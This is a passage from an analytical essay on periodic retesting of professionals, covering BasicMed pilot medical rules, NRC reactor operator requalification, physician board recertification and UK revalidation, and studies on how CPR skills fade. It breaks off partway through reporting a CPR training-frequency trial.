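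This evidence is weaker than it looks because medical problems cause few accidents. In *Determining if there is a medical vs. human factors/experience risk tradeoff*, Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023) counted accidents and incidents from 2017 to 2019 that investigators had attributed to human factors or medical causes. Medical causes accounted for 15 of the 2,143 involving pilots with third-class medical certificates and two of the 214 involving BasicMed pilots. If BasicMed had tripled the rate of medical accidents, the total would have risen by only about 1.4%, far too little for either study to detect.

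The flight hours are uncertain too. When Congress relaxed the medical check, BasicMed pilots stopped reporting their hours to the FAA, which removed some of the data needed to judge the change. Mills and Greenhaw instead used the hours each pilot had reported at earlier exams. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas assumed that BasicMed pilots flew as much as third-class pilots of the same age. Under that assumption, they found that BasicMed pilots had a 40% lower rate of human-factors mishaps.

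Death records give the strongest sign of possible danger. Norris and colleagues started with 29,248 pilots who joined BasicMed in its first year and an equal number of pilots with third-class medical certificates, then excluded those based abroad. BasicMed pilots were 53% more likely to die of medical causes (95% confidence interval 18% to 98%), after adjusting for age and for whether they had needed a special FAA waiver for a health condition. Their risk of dying from a stroke or heart attack, which could disable a pilot in flight, was three times as high.

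The BasicMed pilots were probably less healthy because of who chose BasicMed, not because the program made them ill. Pilots who expect to fail an FAA exam have a good reason to switch, and 31% of the BasicMed group had needed a waiver, compared with 9% of the others. Those who kept third-class certificates had recently satisfied an FAA examiner, so they were bound to be healthier on average. The same self-selection makes doctors who keep up their certification look safer. A fairer test would compare accidents among all private pilots before and after 2017, regardless of medical route.

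The risk may also rise as BasicMed pilots go longer without an FAA exam. Among those who had accidents, the median time since their last exam was only 2.9 years. Most were over 40 and would have needed an exam every two years under the old rules, so they were typically less than a year overdue. Heart disease that an examiner would have caught may take longer than that to cause a crash.

The FAA told Congress in 2023 that BasicMed "did not significantly impact aviation safety" but that the agency needed several more years of data to confirm this, according to *FAA Basic Med Report To Congress* (Blank, 2023), a summary by a physician who examines pilots. By then the program had allowed more than 18,000 people without a current medical certificate to fly ordinary small planes again. Congress loosened the program's limits without waiting for the extra data. The new law, which the FAA put into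 effect with *Regulatory Updates to BasicMed* (2024), lets BasicMed pilots carry six passengers instead of five, in aircraft weighing up to 12,500 pounds, about twice the old limit.

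## Nuclear reactor operators: a test every year

People who work the controls of an American nuclear power plant must pass a test every year for as long as they hold the license. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, licenses reactor operators, who handle the controls, and senior reactor operators, who may also direct them. Part 55 of its regulations sets the same conditions for both. The eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* lists them, including:

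- an operating test every year
- a comprehensive written exam within each retraining program, which can last at most 24 months
- a medical exam every two years
- at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each quarter. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming normal duties.

Under section 55.55, a license lasts six years or until the operator leaves the job, and it covers only one plant. For renewal, the employer certifies that the operator is healthy, competent and up to date with the required tests, and the NRC reviews the operator's record. The operator doesn't have to take an extra exam.

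The case for testing operators so often is that a reactor can run steadily for months, so they get little practice at emergencies during ordinary shifts. The NRC has compared the exams to the regular testing of plant equipment. A backup pump may sit idle for years, and running it now and then is the only way to find out whether it works.

Operators also practice outside the yearly test. Under the standard retraining program in Part 55, they handle a loss of cooling water, a loss of electrical power and several other events every year, usually in a simulator. They practice others, such as control rods that won't move, every two years. They should therefore lose less skill between tests than the private pilots in the FAA's study.

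### The operating test

The plant's owner writes the yearly test and gives it in two parts. The details below come from the NRC's inspection manual, *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024).

In one part of the test, each operator performs at least five tasks alone, with an evaluator watching. Two take place in the control room or simulator and two in the plant, and the fifth can be anywhere. In at least two of the five, the usual method fails and the operator has to find another. For example, a pump that the procedure relies on might not start. Inspectors consider a task too easy if it has only one step, and probably too hard if it has more than 30 steps or takes over 45 minutes.

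In the other part, a whole crew works in a simulator that copies the plant's control room. Each operator goes through at least two scenarios, and each scenario has at least five malfunctions. A crew might lose an instrument and a pump, then face a leak that forces it to shut down the reactor, and find that a backup system hasn't started. At least one malfunction must come after the crew has begun its emergency procedures.

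Each scenario also includes at least two critical tasks, the actions that matter most for safety, and these need precise limits. NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021) gives an example of a badly defined task, in which the operator must start a certain pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. An operator could wait until the pressure reached zero and still meet that standard. The test writer has to add a lower limit, and the operator fails if pressure drops below it before they start the pump.

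The owner's evaluators grade the individuals and the crew, so an operator can fail even if the crew passes.

### When an operator or a crew fails

An operator who fails is normally taken off shift duty, given more training and retested. The retest must be about as demanding as the part the operator failed, with at least 30 written questions, five tasks or two scenarios. The owner can reuse a task or scenario only after changing it enough that the operator has to respond differently. A crew that fails together also retrains and takes another test.

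The NRC pays more attention to a plant's failure rate than to any one person's result. If more than 20% of its operators or crews fail, the NRC treats this as a deficiency in the owner's performance. At 40%, the problem can become a "White" finding, the second-lowest of four levels of seriousness, which brings extra inspections. NRC's *Technical Basis for Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2025) says that these thresholds rest on expert judgment but that experience supports them. Under an earlier scale (NRC, 2005), a White finding required a failure rate above 33% on operating tests.

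The crew failure rate is a crude measure because a plant has few crews. If a plant has five crews, one failure makes the rate 20%, which is just within the limit, and a second makes it 40%.

### Who tests whom

When someone first applies for a license, an NRC examiner gives the operating test. After that, the employer normally writes, gives and grades the tests, and the NRC approves and inspects the program.

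The NRC used to do more of the testing itself. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania misread the situation after a valve stuck open. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Congress responded in the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 by ordering the NRC to set rules for simulator training and for NRC-run requalification exams. The NRC's 1987 rules required every operator to pass an NRC exam during each six-year license, in addition to the owner's tests.

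The NRC dropped that requirement in 1994 and began inspecting the owners' programs instead. Later in the 1990s, it also began letting owners write the entry exams, which only NRC examiners and contractors had written until then. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* (2025) reports that the agency saw the change as a risk to independence, exam security and public confidence. Owners can still ask the NRC to write an entry exam, and each NRC regional office must write at least one a year to keep its examiners in practice.

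Plant owners have a conflict of interest when they test their own operators. If they fail an operator, they lose someone they need on shift and have to pay for retraining. A high failure rate also brings in more inspectors. Both are reasons to write easy tests or grade them generously. But owners could also lose the whole plant in an accident, which is a reason to test strictly. Airlines whose check pilots grade colleagues and AI companies that test their own models are in a similar position.

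Inspections are the main safeguard. Every two years, at least two NRC inspectors typically spend a week at the plant. Under the 2024 manual, they review a complete written exam, at least ten tasks and four scenarios. They look for flaws such as questions that anyone could answer by looking up a page. They also watch part of an operating test and check whether they agree with the owner's grades. Other inspectors, based at the plant, observe operators at work and in training several times a year.

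If the NRC loses confidence in an owner's exams, it can give its own. This makes outside testing a credible threat, but the NRC plans little time for routine checks. The manual budgets about 82 hours a year for a typical site, averaging the two-yearly inspection over both years. That was about 4% of the NRC's routine inspection time before the 2026 cuts.

The NRC also relies on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after Three Mile Island to raise its own standards. By agreement, the NRC generally leaves the institute to follow up on problems the institute finds. The institute has technical expertise, but it isn't independent of the companies whose training it reviews.

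### Examination security

Plants usually test their crews in different weeks, so the first crew could tell the others what to expect. Fewer than half of the questions, tasks and scenario events can be reused from earlier weeks. During a test, the plant's owner has to keep people who have finished a task away from those still waiting to do it. Operators who help write a test can't take the items they wrote.

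The precautions for entry exams are very specific. When someone asked whether a locked exam room could have removable ceiling tiles, the NRC advised that the papers should probably go in a locked cabinet at night if someone could climb over the wall unseen. It doesn't expect owners to protect exams from deliberate hacking.

These precautions have sometimes failed. The NRC's 2025 technical basis describes a case in which several security problems affected most or all of a plant's operators. Inspectors found no resulting errors in the plant and no evidence that anyone would otherwise have failed, but they still rated the case White. That rating seems right, because a passing score is weak evidence of competence if the operator may have seen the questions.

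In a milder case, an owner had repeated too many questions between exams. Inspectors and the owner found that scores on the repeated material were similar to scores on exams without repeats. If many operators had learned the questions in advance, they would probably have scored higher on the repeated material. The NRC gave the case its lowest rating, Green.

### Pass rates

Most people pass the entry exam. According to the NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators*, 35 of the 41 written exams for new reactor operators in fiscal year 2012 had no failures. The percentages it gives for the other six imply nine failures in total. An unusually high failure rate on an exam often reflected problems in the plant's training program.

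These results cover only new applicants, whose employers must certify them as ready before the exam. The NRC also collects the number of failures at each plant after every requalification exam, but the national trend charts it published at the time covered only entry exams.

A high pass rate could mean that operators are very good or that the tests are too easy. Comparing owners' grades with those from an outside exam of the same operators would help show which. The NRC's own requalification exams made such comparisons possible until 1994.

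### Why the safety benefit is so hard to measure

Every licensed reactor operator in the country has to requalify, so there is no untested group to compare them with, whereas California could compare drivers who took renewal tests with drivers who skipped them.

Even a trial would be unlikely to detect an effect on severe accidents. Suppose 100 reactors each have a one in 10,000 chance of a severe accident every year, and dropping the operating test would double it. If regulators dropped the test at half of the reactors and waited 100 years, they would see, on average, half an accident in the group that kept the test and one in the group that dropped it. They could learn almost nothing from that difference, even though a doubled risk of a meltdown would matter a great deal.

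Researchers could instead count less serious events, which are more common. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that the number of events that could have led to a severe accident fell by about 60% between 2000 and 2024. Since 2020, reactors have had about half as many emergency shutdowns a year as in the early 2000s. King, who runs the NRC's day-to-day operations, credits many factors, including plant modifications, better maintenance and more backup equipment. Operators took yearly tests throughout this period, so the trend can't show how much the tests helped.

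A more promising approach would be to check whether operators who did poorly on a test later made more mistakes at work. This would show whether the tests identify riskier operators, though not whether testing makes anyone safer. The answer would still be uncertain, since mistakes also depend on factors such as stress, confusing procedures and time pressure. Plant owners have to keep detailed exam records only until the operator's license is renewed, so a long study would require them to keep the records longer.

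The NRC has estimated that Part 55 requires 171,299 hours of reporting and record-keeping a year from 94 respondents, or about 1,800 hours each. The total includes paperwork for entry exams, but not the time operators spend training and taking tests.

Without direct evidence, the case for yearly tests depends on the same reasons as the case for airline checks. These are good reasons to test operators regularly, but they don't show that a year is the right interval.

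### Longer intervals and lighter inspections

Operators at some new reactors may be tested less often. Developers of advanced reactors can use a newer set of rules, Part 53, instead of the older ones. Section 53.780, *Training, examination, and proficiency program* in the eCFR, requires a complete requalification exam at least every 24 months but doesn't specify a yearly operating test. The owner proposes the type of exam and the passing standard, and the NRC must approve both. The owner also writes a plan for keeping operators in practice, subject to NRC approval, instead of following a fixed minimum number of shifts.

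Part 53 is stricter than Part 55 about failure. Anyone who fails or misses the exam must stop licensed work until they complete any necessary retraining and pass a retake. Under Part 55, the NRC only "may require" more training before the operator returns. Part 53 also requires owners to promptly send the NRC a summary of every operator's results and give it the chance to attend the exams.

The longer interval may be reasonable for reactors designed to cool themselves without an operator's help. But the design differences will also make it hard to tell how the interval affects safety, because if Part 53 reactors have fewer accidents, the design will be a more likely explanation than the exam schedule.

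At existing plants, the tests have not changed, but the NRC has reduced its inspections. In March 2026, it approved changes that, together with others made since 2025, cut its routine inspection hours by 38%. The changes include narrowing the requalification inspection held every two years, according to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). King argues that better safety performance justifies less inspection, and the NRC will keep at least two inspectors based at every existing plant. But inspection is the main check on owners who grade their own operators, and a narrower inspection is more likely to miss lenient grading.

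Another 2026 change could make owners more candid. The NRC no longer counts white findings that owners identify themselves when it decides how closely to oversee a plant, though inspectors still follow up on them. If the NRC applies this to high failure rates, owners will have less reason to write easy tests.

The yearly test could still change. In September 2026, the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor licensing and oversight rules, which would apply to both existing and new plants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The proposal covers Part 55, according to *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (Health Physics Society, 2026).

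## Physicians: a lasting license and a disputed recertification system

An American doctor needs a state medical license to practice. Most doctors earn it by passing a three-part national exam, the USMLE, during medical school and early hospital training. States renew the license every one to three years for a fee, and nearly all also require proof of continuing education. They don't require another exam, so a doctor licensed at 28 can still be treating patients at 75 without the state having tested her again.

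Board certification is separate and formally voluntary. It shows that a doctor has met the standards of a specialty such as cardiology or surgery. But many hospitals require it before a doctor can treat patients there, and some insurers require it before they will pay her. The American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS, 2024), the umbrella body for the 24 main certifying boards, describes a 2018 survey of 850 people who check doctors' credentials for hospitals. In the survey, 71% said their hospital required certification, 40% said it required doctors to take part in recertification, and more than 40% said it made exceptions. Losing certification could therefore end a doctor's job at one hospital and make little difference at another.

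The debate over retesting doctors is almost entirely about board certification. Much of it concerns the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies internists (general physicians for adults) and specialists such as cardiologists and oncologists.

### From one exam a decade to 30 questions a quarter

The American Board of Internal Medicine used to certify doctors for life. It invited them to recertify, but fewer than 10% of those eligible did, according to the commentary *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*. In 1990, the board began issuing certificates that expired after ten years. Doctors it had certified earlier kept their lifetime certificates.

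At first, recertification centered on an exam every ten years. In 2000, the ABMS boards adopted a broader program called maintenance of certification, which added professional conduct, continuing education and projects to improve care. ABIM expanded its version in 2014 with annual fees and more frequent activities, and many doctors objected. The board has since dropped the requirement for individual improvement projects.

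Doctors also disliked the exam itself. They gave up time with patients to study for it, much of the exam covered conditions they never treated, and they got little feedback. It didn't encourage steady learning either. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* (Buscemi, Wang and colleagues, 2013) cites a report that about 75% of doctors started recertification in the ninth year of the ten-year cycle, and proposes a shorter annual test instead.

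In 2022, ABIM launched the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment (LKA), an alternative to its ten-year exam. The LKA gives a doctor 30 questions every quarter for five years. A question might describe a patient with diabetes and failing kidneys and ask which drug to add. The doctor answers at home, may look things up, and immediately sees the right answer with an explanation. She receives a pass or fail result at the end of the five years. By ABIM's count, 85% of the doctors due for an assessment in the first months of 2026 chose the LKA over the ten-year exam.

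The open-book format has become harder to police. According to ABIM's *Internal Medicine Board Meeting Summary Spring 2026* (2026), doctors may use any resource they would consult in practice except another person, but they may not copy whole questions into an AI tool. The board's president, Furman McDonald, said the vast majority use the LKA appropriately. But a doctor could presumably describe the case to an AI tool in her own words without breaking the rule. Her score would then partly reflect the tool's performance, which may be fair if she also uses it with patients but makes the score a poor measure of what she knows without it.

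### Costs, time and pass rates

In 2024, ABIM charged $220 a year for a doctor's first certificate and $120 for each additional one. These fees covered the LKA, but the ten-year exam cost another $700. Doctors have about four minutes for each LKA question, so the 120 questions a year take at most about eight hours. They must also earn 100 points from approved learning activities every five years.

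ABIM reports that 99% of the certificates due for assessment in 2025 met the requirement. This isn't a pass rate, because about 90% of those certificates were in the LKA, where doctors only had to answer enough questions to stay enrolled. The first doctors to join the LKA finish their five years in December 2026, so nobody had lost a certificate because of a low LKA score by the end of 2025.

| ABIM assessments in 2025 | Certificates | Successful |
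| --- | --- | --- |
| LKA (participation only) | 84,406 | 99% |
| Separate pathway for heart specialists | 5,474 | 95% |
| Ten-year exam, first attempt when due | 3,337 | 94% |
| Ten-year exam, taken in the extra year | 635 | 81% |

Doctors who fall short get an extra year, during which they remain certified and can take the long exam. ABIM counts doctors entering that year as having met the requirement. Without them, the figure for 2025 would be about 97%.

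In the end, doctors did not meet the requirement for 940 certificates, or 1%. For 820 of these, the doctor never took the exam during the extra year. Some of these doctors may have retired or stopped needing the certificate, while others may have expected to fail. The other 120, about one in 800 of all certificates, were lost after the doctor took the exam and failed.

### Doctors certified just before and after 1990

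The 1990 cutoff created a natural experiment, because the year of certification determined who had to recertify, regardless of how conscientious they were. A doctor certified in 1989 never had to recertify, while one certified in 1991 did, though the two had trained at nearly the same time.

In *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014), Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues made this comparison using patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. They counted hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented and added up the cost of each patient's care. The 1991 group had to recertify in 2001, so the researchers compared 1999–2000 with 2002–2005.

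| | Certified 1991, had to recertify | Certified 1989, exempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 956 | 974 |
| Preventable admissions per 1,000 patients a year, before | 37.9 | 37.0 |
| Preventable admissions per 1,000 patients a year, after | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| Cost per patient a year, before | $5,157 | $5,133 |
| Cost per patient a year, after | $7,633 | $7,793 |

Admissions rose in both groups, presumably in part because the patients were getting older. After adjustment, the difference between the two increases was 0.1 per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 fewer to 1.9 more. The requirement therefore probably did not reduce preventable admissions by more than about 3%.

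Costs per patient grew by $167 less among doctors who had to recertify (95% confidence interval $64 to $271). This is only about 2.5% of spending, but it would easily justify the program if the requirement caused it. At about 88 sampled patients for each of these doctors, the saving would be nearly $15,000 per doctor a year, many times the fees. ABMS suggests that savings across Medicare could reach billions of dollars.

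Comparing only two groups of doctors, from 1989 and 1991, gives limited support for that conclusion, because anything else that changed differently for the two groups could have produced the gap. The study also doesn't show what the doctors did differently, and it evaluated an early form of the program, long before the LKA.

Hayes, Jackson and colleagues (2014), in *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, compared 71 internists whose certificates expired with 34 who had lifetime ones, drawn from four Veterans Affairs medical centers. They used ten measures, such as how many patients had their blood pressure under control and how many took aspirin after a heart attack. After adjustment, the groups didn't differ significantly on any measure.

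The study is too small to rule out useful differences. For aspirin, the odds could have been anywhere from 42% lower to 68% higher among doctors with expiring certificates. The researchers adjusted for years since certification, but they had hardly any doctors of equal seniority to compare. By 2012, every doctor with a lifetime certificate had been certified for more than 20 years, and almost everyone else for less. Gray and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing doctors certified two years apart.

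The best evidence on what happens when a board makes doctors recertify comes from these two studies and the anesthesiologists' switch in 2000. It shows a possible saving but no clear benefit to patients' health, and none of it covers deaths.

### Exam results, discipline and deaths

Studies that compare doctors by their exam results, or by whether they kept up their certification, report much larger differences.

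ABIM researchers followed 47,971 general internists certified between 1990 and 2003, starting ten years after each was certified. About 2% were disciplined. Doctors who hadn't passed the recertification exam by the ten-year mark were later disciplined at 2.09 times the rate of those who had (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.39). Among those who took the exam, doctors with higher scores were disciplined less often. Discipline was no less common in states that required more continuing education, which casts some doubt on continuing education as the only thing most states require for renewal.

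Medical knowledge probably has something to do with discipline, even if careful doctors are also more likely both to pass exams and to stay out of trouble. The ABIM researchers compared doctors who took the exam and failed with those who never took it. If taking the exam were simply a sign of diligence, the doctors who failed should have had better records, but the two groups had similar rates of discipline. Adjusting for supervisors' ratings of the doctors' professionalism during training also made almost no difference.

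The pattern was different among anesthesiologists who missed their recertification deadline. Six of the 134 who had taken the exam and failed were disciplined (4.5%), compared with six of the 67 who had passed but neglected another requirement (9.0%). These numbers are too small to show that the exam was useless, but they fit the idea that neglecting requirements is itself a warning sign.

In *Associations between initial American Board of Internal Medicine certification and maintenance of certification status*, Norcini, Weng and colleagues (2022) examined 184,115 hospitalizations for heart attack or heart failure in Pennsylvania from 2012 to 2017. Their recertification comparison covered 54,464 hospitalizations under 820 doctors who were due to recertify. In-hospital deaths were 2.6% among patients whose doctors had kept up their certification and 3.4% among those whose doctors had let it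 lapse. After adjustment, the odds of death were about 20% lower with a recertified doctor (95% confidence interval 7% to 30% lower), or roughly six fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

Comparing doctors within the same hospital gave nearly the same result, so better hospitals don't explain it. Norcini and colleagues note that the reduction is similar in size to the benefit of aspirin after a heart attack. But researchers established aspirin's benefit by giving it to some patients at random, whereas these doctors chose whether to recertify. A doctor who is ill, burned out or about to retire may let a certificate lapse and also give worse care. ABIM acknowledged in its announcement that the study couldn't establish causality.

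The researchers left out doctors certified before 1990. Comparing deaths among patients of doctors certified just before and just after the cutoff would have been a much better test of whether the requirement saves lives, though there may have been too few doctors for a clear answer.

Recent studies have used LKA scores instead:

- ABIM (2025) reported on more than 4,000 hospital doctors and 260,000 hospitalizations. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000.
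- Among 7,089 internists, 28.6% of the top quarter's patients received at least one of 25 tests or treatments that rarely help, compared with 31% of the bottom quarter's, according to ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026).
- ABIM described a study of endocrinologists in October 2026. After guidelines began recommending two types of diabetes drug for high-risk patients, prescriptions of one rose over 30% more among patients of high scorers. For the other, scores made no difference.

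### Why a test that predicts may not improve anything

Patients of doctors who score high on the exam may do better even if the exam hasn't changed how any doctor practices. Similarly, a blood test can identify people at high risk of a heart attack, but it makes them safer only if someone acts on the result and the action works.

The study of hospital deaths compared doctors' first-year LKA scores with the outcomes of patients treated in the two years before the doctors started the LKA. The LKA can't have caused a difference that already existed. The study shows that the questions measure something related to good care, but it doesn't show whether answering them helps.

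Exams taken once, at the start of a career, also predict patient outcomes. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes*, found an 8% gap in seven-day deaths between the top and bottom quarters on ABIM's entry exam, about the same as for the LKA. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, linked higher scores on the licensing exam to fewer deaths. Doctors who do well on one exam tend to do well on the next, so some of what a retest detects was already known. But a retest also adds information. In ABIM's study of discipline, failing to pass the recertification exam still predicted disciplinary action after the researchers adjusted for entry exam scores.

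To improve care, the requirement has to do at least one of three things. The first is to stop the weakest doctors from practicing. It hardly does this now, since only about one certificate in 800 was lost in 2025 after a failed exam, and those doctors kept their state licenses. If a quarter of doctors have noticeably worse results than the best quarter, removing one in 800 would leave nearly all of that weaker quarter at work.

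Certification could steer patients and hospitals toward better doctors, but the public sees only whether a doctor is certified, not her exam score. A patient choosing between two certified internists can't tell which one scored in the top quarter.

The third, learning, is the most promising and the main purpose of the LKA's design. In the survey *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as a driver for learning*, 95% of 1,015 endocrinologists said they learned from answering the questions, and 53% said they had changed patients' care or planned to. Low scorers were more likely than high scorers to say their results had prompted them to study, as a regulator would hope. But people often overstate how much a course or test has changed them, and a planned change may never happen. Jonathan Vandergrift, who led the study of low-value care, says researchers still need to find out whether doctors who raise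 their scores then order fewer unnecessary tests.

ABIM could test this without exempting anyone. It could randomly assign some doctors extra LKA questions on a new guideline and others extra questions on a different topic, then compare what the two groups prescribe. A difference would be good evidence that the questions improve care, at least on the topics they cover. It wouldn't show that doctors need a pass mark or the threat of losing a certificate.

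### The boards and their critics

The boards argue that knowledge fades, medicine changes, and doctors are poor judges of the gaps in their own knowledge. ABMS cites research finding that new evidence takes an average of 17 years to reach routine practice. ABMS concludes that doctors who choose their own courses will tend to miss the subjects they most need.

Medical knowledge fades unevenly. *Medical knowledge decline* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared physician assistants' results at certification and about six years later, and linked the decline to how rarely they used what they had learned. Some of the loss may therefore do patients little harm. For example, an oncologist who treats only breast cancer can safely forget a good deal about leukemia. ABIM now offers versions of the LKA with more questions on areas such as breast cancer or liver disease, which partly answers the complaint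 that the tests are irrelevant. Neither the LKA nor the long exam tests hands-on skill, which hospitals check separately in a few areas such as resuscitation.

Critics also point to the boards' conflict of interest. ABIM sets the requirement, collects the fees and employs many of the researchers who study whether the requirement works. Three of the five researchers on the Pennsylvania study were ABIM employees. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and Gray, an ABIM researcher, led the 2014 study that found no effect on admissions. But the conflict can influence which questions researchers ask and which results get publicity. ABMS's *Research Shows Physicians Participating in Continuing Certification Less Likely to Face Disciplinary Actions* (2023), an advocacy sheet, cites the low discipline rate the anesthesiology study found among doctors who met the requirements, but the study's fairer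 comparison of the old and new rules found no clear benefit. Since 2024, an ABMS foundation has paid outside researchers to evaluate the boards' programs, which should help, though ABMS still provides the money.

The critics have interests too. The National Board of Physicians and Surgeons (NBPAS) sells a competing recertification based on continuing education, without an exam. NBPAS says that several major accreditors of hospitals and health plans accept it. On a page about the Veterans Affairs study, NBPAS complains that ABMS always omits that paper from its marketing, but ABMS does discuss it in its 2024 review of the evidence.

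Some of the boards' own leaders chose not to recertify. Buscemi and colleagues found that by June 2012, only six of the 26 ABIM board members with lifetime certificates in internal medicine had voluntarily renewed them. They were more likely to renew their subspecialty certificates, as 13 of 17 had done in 2009. A leader who no longer practices general medicine has little reason to take a general exam, but the same is true of many ordinary specialists.

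Doctors and the public disagree about recertification. In a 2016 survey of more than 4,500 doctors, cited by ABMS, only 14% thought maintenance of certification was worth the time and effort. In a 2023 poll for the board that certifies emergency physicians, 98% of the public said those doctors should be retested. Neither figure is strong evidence of whether retesting works. The doctors were also judging an older version of the program, and frequent short questions seem to be more popular.

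Buscemi and colleagues describe measuring care directly as another way to improve it. In 2002, the main body that accredits American hospitals introduced standard measures of how they treated heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Over the next two years, the share of heart attack patients given aspirin on arrival rose from 78% to 93%. There was no control group, and aspirin use may have been rising anyway, but this is a far bigger change than any study has tied to a recertification requirement. Measuring care works best where experts agree on the right treatment and hospitals record it. Missed diagnoses are much harder to count, and an exam may be more useful there.

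### Revalidation in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, the license itself depends on a periodic check. Since December 2012, doctors have had to "revalidate" with the General Medical Council, the national regulator, normally every five years. Those who refuse can lose the right to practice, not just a certificate, as happens to American doctors who ignore ABIM's requirements.

For revalidation, a doctor meets each year with an appraiser, usually another doctor, to discuss her work. There is no routine exam. She brings records of her continuing education, efforts to improve care, serious incidents and complaints. At least once every five years, she also collects feedback from patients and colleagues. A senior doctor, often her hospital's medical director, then recommends that the regulator renew her license or postpone the decision, or reports that she isn't taking part.

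Appraisal covers things that a multiple-choice question can't, such as whether a surgeon listens to nurses or keeps getting the same complaint. But the result depends on what evidence the doctor brings and how closely the appraiser questions it. Doctors usually choose which colleagues to ask for feedback, so a friendly doctor whose knowledge is out of date could do well. Because appraisers don't use a common test, the regulator also can't compare one doctor's knowledge with another's.

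A group of universities led by Plymouth evaluated the system at the regulator's request and published its final report in 2018. Annual appraisal had become normal for nearly every doctor. But in the evaluators' survey of more than 26,000 doctors, only about four in ten said their latest appraisal had led them to change their practice, behavior or learning. The evaluation did not establish that patients were safer. The United Kingdom brought nearly all its doctors into the system within a few years and exempted no group comparable to the Americans certified before 1990, so researchers had no good control group.

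## Resuscitation skills: how fast they fade and how often to refresh them

The authorities that chose one year for reactor operators, two for private pilots and ten for American internists had little evidence about which interval works best. Researchers have directly compared several intervals for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). CPR means pressing hard and fast on the chest of someone whose heart has stopped, often with rescue breaths, to keep blood moving until a defibrillator or a medical team can restart the heart. Most people who learn CPR seldom use it, but they have no time to look it up when they need it.

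CPR is also unusually easy to measure. A training manikin with sensors can record how deep and fast each compression is, and whether the chest comes all the way back up. Instructors who judge compressions by eye are often wrong, according to *Part 12* (2025), the American Heart Association's latest guidelines on teaching resuscitation.

A CPR certificate usually lasts two years.

### How many people still meet the standard

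*Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Competency Retention Among Registered Nurses* (AL-Helih, Al-Ruzzieh and colleagues, 2026) reports on 265 nurses at a Jordanian cancer hospital who took a standard course in basic life support, which covers CPR and defibrillator use. All passed the practical test at the end of the course. The researchers retested each nurse once, after one, three or six months. Most of those retested after one month had already fallen below the standard.

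The table compares these results with those of three other studies. Smith (1999), in *Evaluation of Staff's Retention of BCLS and ACLS Skills*, tested nurses at a US Army hospital in basic life support and advanced life support, which adds drugs and other treatments. *Impact of structured basic life-support course on nurses' cardiopulmonary resuscitation knowledge* covers 57 nurses in a children's department, and *Three-Month Retention of Basic Life Support with an Automated External Defibrillator* covers members of the public. A dash means there is no figure.

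| Share meeting the standard | Right after training | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical care nurses, Jordan | 100% | 17% | 27% | 17% | – |
| General ward nurses, Jordan | 100% | 26% | 8% | 9% | – |
| Army hospital nurses, basic | – | – | 63% | – | 58% |
| Army hospital nurses, advanced | – | – | 30% | – | 14% |
| Children's nurses, CPR by one rescuer | 63% | – | – | 16% | – |
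| Members of the public | – | – | 11% | – | – |

The Army figures are less reliable than they look. Only 52 nurses finished the basic life support tests, spread over four retest dates, so the drop from 63% to 58% amounts to less than one person. In Smith's first test, which is more informative, 71% of the nurses failed basic life support even though all of them had taken a course within the previous ten and a half months.

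The pass rates differ so much partly because the tests differ. In Jordan, a nurse who missed any required item failed. The members of the public did more than 13 of 17 steps adequately on average, yet only about one in nine passed. Someone with an 80% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, would get all 17 right only about 2% of the time. A person who fails one of these tests may still be able to help in an emergency, because a patient is much better off with a rescuer who forgets a step than with no rescuer.

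Some parts of the skill also last longer than others. Among the children's nurses, the share giving effective compressions as part of a pair fell from 86% to 63% in six months, but the share using a bag and mask properly rose slightly, from 93% to 97%, perhaps because they used the bag and mask at work. Knowledge fades less than technique. *Traditional versus blended CPR training program*, a randomized trial, found that trainees' knowledge fell slightly by six months and then stayed level until twelve. A written test at renewal would therefore miss much of the decline in skill, as it would with private pilots.

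Not every study finds such a steep decline. *Skill retention after school-based CPR training*, which pools 18 studies of schoolchildren, reports that skills held for at least two to four months and that the later decline was not statistically significant. But I know of no group in these studies for which a two-year interval looks safe.

### Monthly, quarterly, half-yearly or yearly practice

Rob Anderson of the Northern Ontario School of Medicine led the main trial of training frequency, *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019). The participants were nurses from intensive care, emergency, operating rooms and ordinary wards at a hospital in Sudbury, Ontario. Anderson's team randomly assigned them to practice CPR every one, three, six or twelve months.

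At each session, a nurse did two minutes of CPR on a manikin while a screen showed how well she was doing and a coach gave advice. If her CPR wasn't "excellent," she tried again, up to three attempts in all. Excellent meant that at least 90% of her compressions were 50 to 60 millimeters deep, at a rate of 100 to 120 a minute, with the chest coming fully back up each time.

Only 5% of the nurses met that standard at the start, according to the medical school's announcement, NOSM (2019), although most health workers take basic life support training every year. After twelve months, the team tested the 167 nurses who remained in the analysis:

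- 58% of those who practiced monthly performed excellent CPR
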